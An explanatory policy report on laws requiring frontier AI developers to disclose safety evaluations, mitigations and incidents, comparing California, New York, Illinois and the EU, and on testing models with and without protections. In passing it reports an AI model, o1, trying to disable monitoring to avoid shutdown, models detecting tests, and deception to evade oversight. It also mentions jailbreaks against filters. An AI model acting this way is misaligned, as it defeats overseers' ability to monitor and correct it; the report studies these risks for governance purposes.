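# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety evaluations and mitigations, and its effect on oversight

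## What are safety evaluations and mitigations, and who needs to know about them?

California, the European Union and a few other jurisdictions have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, to disclose how they test their systems for danger and what they do about the dangers they find. Each law sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue to determine which companies it covers. Legislators expect disclosure to bring safety problems to the attention of people who can act on them. How well it does so depends on what developers write down and who reads it.

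### Tests and protections

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave dangerously. In one early test of behaviour, testers gave o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a goal. They then gave it access to information that someone was monitoring its actions and would shut it down for acting on that goal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, says that o1 tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Tests of capability are more like exams, with human experts for comparison. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though newer models have long since replaced both o1 and o3.

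Neither figure measures danger directly. A virology score shows what a model knows, but not whether a novice could make a pathogen with its help, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that exams written for people can be a poor guide to what models do in use. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer may therefore test in good faith and still miss a dangerous capability.

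A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce a risk. Four kinds are common, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has examples of each. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. A misuse filter is a separate program that screens messages between user and model and blocks dangerous ones, such as those giving help with a biological weapon. Monitoring means checking records of use for signs of misuse or of misbehaviour by the model. It can cover the developer's own use, as when Anthropic runs automated checks on internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Weight security protects the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without filters or monitoring.

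Developers combine these measures because each has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues compare them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, and to the way vaccines, masks and hand-washing together hold back a disease that none of them stops alone. The combination fails if all the layers share a weakness, and developers can find weaknesses only by testing, so each mitigation needs its own evaluation. To test a filter, developers employ red teams, who try to break it, and offer bounties to outsiders who get past it. Anthropic also searches for universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that defeat a model's protections across a wide range of requests.

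An evaluation of a mitigation has to cover where the mitigation operates as well as how well it resists attack. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Red-teaming the filters would not have caught this, because it tests filters that are switched on. Many developers also plan for pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluation, which in its strict form means running the same test on a model without its protections and then with them.

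### The documents

Developers record all this in several kinds of document, and companies and laws do not agree on the names.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds trigger action, and what action it then takes. Because the framework covers models that do not yet exist, the developer's promises are conditional. For example, a developer may promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model gives novices meaningful help in making a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level of capability. At "Critical", it requires development to stop until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Frameworks differ considerably in where they set thresholds and in how drastic the last step is. Bengio and colleagues note that some provide for deleting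 a model's weights and others only for pausing.

A model report, which companies often call a system card, accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests and mitigations. Readers can use it to check whether the developer did what its framework promised for that model.

A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risks from all its models together, including those it uses only inside the company. Anthropic plans one every three to six months. Unlike the company's system cards, these reports examine security controls and safeguards alongside the models' abilities, and give an overall rating for each risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks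 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means models acting on aims their developer did not intend. The risk report with the higher estimate also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. Model reports accompany releases, and Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, so someone who read only model reports might never have heard of it.

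A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong, usually in confidence with an authority. The laws define certain events as critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within a fixed time. One example from California's *SB 53* (2025) is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

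### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows which tests it ran, which ones it dropped, and what failed, while outsiders know only what it chose to publish and what they can learn by using the finished product. Governments are not much better informed than other outsiders. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems that now dominate the field, because regulators had not anticipated them.

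The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. Bommasani and colleagues report that the developers disclosed more about risks (an average score of 47%) than about mitigations (31%). These scores are a rough measure, and they predate most of the disclosure laws.

The gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, because outsiders can't try the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that companies use such models for AI research, where a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research. The paper also grants that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of internal safeguards could help a competitor, an attacker trying to evade them, or a misaligned model. Developers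 therefore redact some information from published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February risk report, including the title. Readers have no direct way to tell whether a redaction was necessary or merely convenient for the developer.

Developers themselves do not know some of what outsiders would like to know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new, and that they can disclose only what they have found out. Publishing a weak test may let somebody notice that it is weak, but does not improve the test itself.

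### Three readers

Who that somebody is makes a difference, because the public, regulators and auditors can do quite different things with the same document.

The public here includes researchers, journalists and customers. A researcher can try to reproduce a result, and a journalist can compare a model report with the framework that preceded it. A business that builds on the model can add its own protections or buy from someone else. None of them can force a developer to answer a question. Still, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, so Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure to be public in most cases.

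Regulators can compel answers, seek penalties and write new rules. If a government learns that a model has new biological capabilities, it can also have its national security experts propose further evaluations. According to Kolt and colleagues, an agency can use reports only if it has the security to keep them safe, the expertise to understand them, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They say governments have yet to develop this combination.

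In an external audit, an independent party with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices. An auditor cannot fine anyone, but can say whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey may well have been right, but a reader who knows the sample size will be less confident in the conclusion than one who sees only the words "very low".

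Researchers disagree somewhat about which readers should come first. Kolt and colleagues would give details of how developers train their models only to governments, and would share information on risks and mitigations with governments, other participating developers and selected independent experts. They do not include the general public. Much of their difference with the California report by Bommasani and colleagues disappears when one considers how each piece of information could be used. Anyone can use the fact that a company's filters were off for eleven months, and publishing it after the filters are back on does not help attackers. Publishing a working method for defeating those filters could help them, and in that case Bommasani and colleagues also favour warning the affected companies before telling the public.

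### From promises to law

Publication was voluntary at first. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the US government in July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework that September, according to its *Voluntary commitments*.

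In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to more specific commitments than before, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, assess whether its mitigations worked, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. The companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

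Nobody could enforce these voluntary commitments, and some companies already seemed to be falling behind on their promises. Four developers had agreed in 2023 to let the British government test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Many companies did publish safety frameworks, though the quality was uneven. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that issued or updated one in 2025.

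California's first attempt at a binding rule went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that voluntary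 commitments "are not enforceable".

Both men had a point. The governor wanted evidence before rules, but most of the evidence was held by companies that no rule obliged to share it. The experts whom Newsom then asked for advice published their California Report in June 2025. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which the state would rely on developers' expertise and ask them to publish what they know, while verifying through independent evaluators, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Bommasani and colleagues described transparency as a means, and often an insufficient one. They took seriously the critics who fear "transparency washing", which is close to what later sections call performative disclosure, meaning disclosure that satisfies the rule but gives no one a basis for detecting or correcting a safety problem.

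Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the act dropped several of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, and mostly kept to transparency. In the act's findings, the legislature credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice but judged that some did not report consistently or fully enough. Large developers must now publish a framework and comply with it or face civil penalties, which makes the central promise of Seoul a legal obligation. The European Union's AI Act had entered into force in 2024, followed in 2025 by a code of practice to help developers comply.

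A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described it as a way of producing the evidence that future policy will need, and noted that New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks. The act relies more on trust than on verification, because a large developer must state how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model but does not have to use any. The paper advises California to strengthen the evaluators and assessors on whom verification depends.

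## What do current laws require AI developers to disclose?

Three American states and the European Union have laws requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. The EU's AI Act has applied to new frontier models since August 2025. The state laws share most of their wording and rely mainly on summaries that developers publish, while the EU relies on a much fuller report that developers send to a regulator.

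### Which companies and which risks

The three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties apply only to these companies. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short notice with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

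The AI Act covers more companies. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the European Commission to update it.

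The state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines narrowly. The definition covers only a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that harmed thousands of people one at a time, for instance with bad medical advice, would fall outside the definition. The EU rules also list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they add large-scale manipulation and direct developers to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

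### SB 53 step by step

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing their approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer mitigates that risk, and how it reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally might get around oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or prescribe any tests, so each developer decides what counts as dangerous and how to respond.

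A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. This is the act's strongest provision, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a broken promise without proving that anyone was harmed. But the developer decides what to promise and can change the framework later. It must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public could therefore learn of a weakened commitment up to a month after the change. The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" further safeguards.

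A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments required by the developer's framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. The act does not separately require developers to report how well their mitigations performed. A developer may include this among its results or "other steps", but it could also describe a filter without reporting how often attackers got past it.

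The act requires a transparency report only for models released to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic planned for Model 2, does not need one. But a large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The agency must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the agency will publish an annual report on incidents, but the act does not require one on internal use.

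SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the act requires, so blog posts and voluntary risk reports also carry some legal weight. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake based on a weak test may therefore be lawful, and the ban does not require developers to run tests.

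#### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition has four clauses:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone does not qualify under this clause.
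2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. This clause takes in the high thresholds described above, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

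Only the last clause can apply before someone is harmed, and it applies only if the developer notices the deception and judges that it raises the risk of catastrophe. The list omits many failures of mitigations. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months, but this would probably not count, because no one is known to have been hurt and the cause was the company's settings rather than a deceptive model.

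Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. For these employees, the act defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than it does elsewhere, and includes the theft of model weights if it leads to property loss.

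A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not give the state a routine right to read that text. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

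### New York and Illinois

New York's original bill, the RAISE Act, was tougher. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments also define large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the law's scope.

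The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies, almost word for word, California's requirements for a framework and a transparency report, its ban on false statements, and its definition of a critical safety incident. One small difference is that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The deadline for reporting incidents is also much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and cannot wait until its own investigation ends.

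New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the office's costs. A developer that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. More important in the long run, the office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what followed an incident. California's agency has no comparable power under SB 53. Maximum penalties under the New York act are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower provisions of its own and does not require an audit.

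Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audits as the law's main advance on the earlier California and New York laws. The rest of the law combines New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and penalties with California's protection for whistleblowers, and includes the framework and transparency report that both states require. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies.

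From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises or take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

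The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. SB 315 does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good or the model is safe. The audit does cover the rules on redaction, so someone outside the company can compare the full text with the published one and assess whether each deletion was necessary. This partly solves a problem that the earlier laws leave open. The state may see less than the auditor does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the law as signed, confirms that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report.

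### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act covers these duties briefly, and a code of practice gives the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

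The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, their full safety framework and a "Model Report" for each model. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The regulator can use these samples to see, for example, whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer.

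The code requires far more on mitigations than the state laws do. The company must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it withstands attack, and state its limitations. It must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This is close to the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation comparison described earlier. The company's tests must consider whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated a mitigation, which seems to cover a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor filters.

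The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and must normally issue a new version every six months for its most capable models (Samwald et al.). The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. It may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if a company acting in good faith sends an interim report first.

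The public gets much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the mitigations. A developer could therefore comply with the code while disclosing less to the public in Europe than SB 53 requires in California.

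The code also requires a company to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier model that qualifies as safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access for further research, including access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

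The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline also applies to the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The company must then send updates on unresolved incidents every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

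The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute. Article 101 of the AI Act allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The four regimes compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
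|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Public: evaluations** | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, in machine-readable form | Summary of results, if necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
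| **Public: mitigations** | Approach in framework; steps taken to follow it | As California, in more detail | As California, plus redacted audit report | High-level description, on the same condition |
| **Regulator only** | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | As California | As California | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on harm |
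| **Redaction** | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties; developer must give reasons | As California | As California | Public version: commercial secrets and details that weaken mitigations. Regulator's version: only if national security law requires |
| **Independent check** | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

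The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is $300 million, or 3%. The state fines may still matter, because a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and questions under oath, but $1 million is a small penalty for withholding an embarrassing result.

### The federal position

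No federal statute imposes comparable duties, and the federal government has tried for much of the past two years to stop states from imposing them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, argued that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their children" until Congress had passed its own protections, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

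The White House then tried to override state AI laws with an executive order in late 2025. An order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so this one relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy. New York enacted the RAISE Act within weeks of the order, and Illinois followed in July. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state regulation but also an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

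On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Its commitments include deadlines for engaging outside auditors and for setting minimum standards.

A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines breaks no law, as with the promises made in 2023 and at Seoul. But a large developer that publicly misdescribed an audit of its catastrophic-risk controls might violate the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53.

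The state laws also allow for a federal system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California's agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar clause. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its entire act, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The accord would need to become a law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent standards before developers could use it to meet state requirements.

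### Cost, patchwork and compelled speech

Opponents of these laws object to their cost. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, accused many states of importing European-style regulation and urged Congress to set a national policy that would protect innovation and small businesses. The direct burden of the state laws is modest, however. They put most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which already published frameworks and system cards, and they accept a system card as the transparency report. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules designed for the largest developers also affect the startups that build on their models. The rules could raise prices or slow releases for those startups, though writing a few summaries seems unlikely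 to add much to the cost of a frontier model. The objection is stronger for annual audits and the EU's external testing, which cost more.

SB 53 spares small companies, but this means it leaves out the small, specialised models that worried Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that such models may need further legislation.

State frontier AI laws have mostly avoided the patchwork of inconsistent rules that critics say developers will face. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main state bills after SB 1047 had already moved towards transparency and away from liability, and shared several features. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between those two states minor but meaningful, and consider the convergence more important. Newsom's signing statement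 had offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers release their models across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

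The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reaches a similar conclusion about state AI laws in general, and suggests they could be a template for a federal law. Some reporting duties still overlap. After a single serious incident, a developer might have to notify California within 15 days, New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and the AI Office on another schedule. It can handle this by working to the shortest deadline. A drawback of convergence is that New York and Illinois have also copied California's omissions. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so none requires a report when someone steals a model's weights and no one has yet been hurt.

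The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and the 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that might violate the amendment. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, but they are stricter about compelled opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two of the state's disclosure laws. One, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online businesses to assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The other, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report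 how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed question. A defender of SB 53 could reply that the law concerns what a product can do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon, and not which ideas people should be allowed to read. The law also lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods. This defence is strongest for test results and incident reports, which are matters of fact, and weaker for the framework, because a company that thinks catastrophic risk is a myth must still explain how it manages that risk. A US law that made developers justify their conclusions, as under the EU's code, would probably face a more serious legal challenge than one that required only results.

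## What must a developer report for outsiders to judge whether its mitigations work?

To judge a developer's protections, outsiders need to know more than that its model refused every dangerous request in a test. They also need to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing, how many requests the testers made, and how hard the testers tried to get an answer. The American state laws let the developer decide whether to report most of these details. The EU's code calls for many of them, but mainly in reports to the regulator.

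### Testing with and without the protections

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities both with and without its protections, and report both results. The version without protections, called the pre-mitigation model, should refuse nothing and be at least as capable as the released one. Ordinary training may never produce such a model, because developers often teach a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for the test.

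Suppose a released model correctly answers 5 of 100 questions about making chemical weapons. It may not know the other 95 answers, or it may know most of them and refuse to give them. The score is the same either way, but a jailbreak would help an attacker only in the second case, where it would help a great deal. Testing the helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards against answering, shows which explanation is right. But if the developer publishes only that version's score, say 80, readers will overestimate the risk of the released product, because ordinary users don't have access to the unprotected model.

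Bowen and colleagues work through the four possible combinations:

| | Released model refuses dangerous requests | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected model lacks the ability** | Low risk, even if someone removes the protections | Release may be safe, but a more capable model would need stronger protections |
| **Unprotected model has the ability** | Safety rests on the protections, so the developer must restrict access and guard the weights | Unsafe to release in any form until the protections improve |

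Some of the most capable models have dangerous abilities and depend on protections to prevent misuse. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic already treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, the pre-mitigation result shows how much help it could give where the protections are missing, as in a stolen copy or in the unfiltered exchanges with Anthropic's contractors.

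Developers also sell the same abilities with different levels of protection. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the company gave selected partners Mythos 5, which it did not design to be safe for general use. Outsiders could learn little from Fable 5's refusal rate about what a Mythos 5 user could obtain.

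Bowen and colleagues tested their approach on four models from 2024. They had no access to the unprotected versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer almost every time. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly on the multiple-choice questions, at 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but had lower multiple-choice scores, at 55% and 45%.

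The conclusions depend on how much knowledge one considers dangerous. If 60% is too much, GPT-4o needed better protections before any release, while o1 depended on protections that seemed to work, and OpenAI's priority should have been to secure o1's weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models were fit for release, and GPT-4o's compliance was a warning about its successors. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of the models, because the models are long obsolete and 39 requests is a small sample (10–15% is four to six requests).

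Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model both with and without its mitigations helps developers plan, even if one of the tests is enough to argue that the model is safe, by showing either that it lacks a dangerous ability or that the released version reliably refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the same training is likely to protect a dangerous one, and a pre-mitigation score shows how bad a breach would be. This is a strong reason for developers to run both tests, but a weaker reason to make them publish both when the unprotected model plainly lacks the ability.

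Making a helpful-only version of a model creates a security risk, because the version would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend tight access controls. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and is less useful for dealing with models that deceive their developers.

### What developers disclose

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had published and found that only OpenAI, in its report on o1, compared a model in detail with and without mitigations. Anthropic reported whether "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models crossed set thresholds, but not how often those versions still refused or how the released models performed. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with mitigations. It reported that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate, and its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data,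 which made the refusals easy to remove. Meta summarised its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

In this review, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions, that they had no common methods, and that many reported their results too vaguely to inform policy.

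By 2026 the largest developers had partly addressed the lack of tests on both the helpful-only and fully trained versions of their models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, for example, gave results for both on a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

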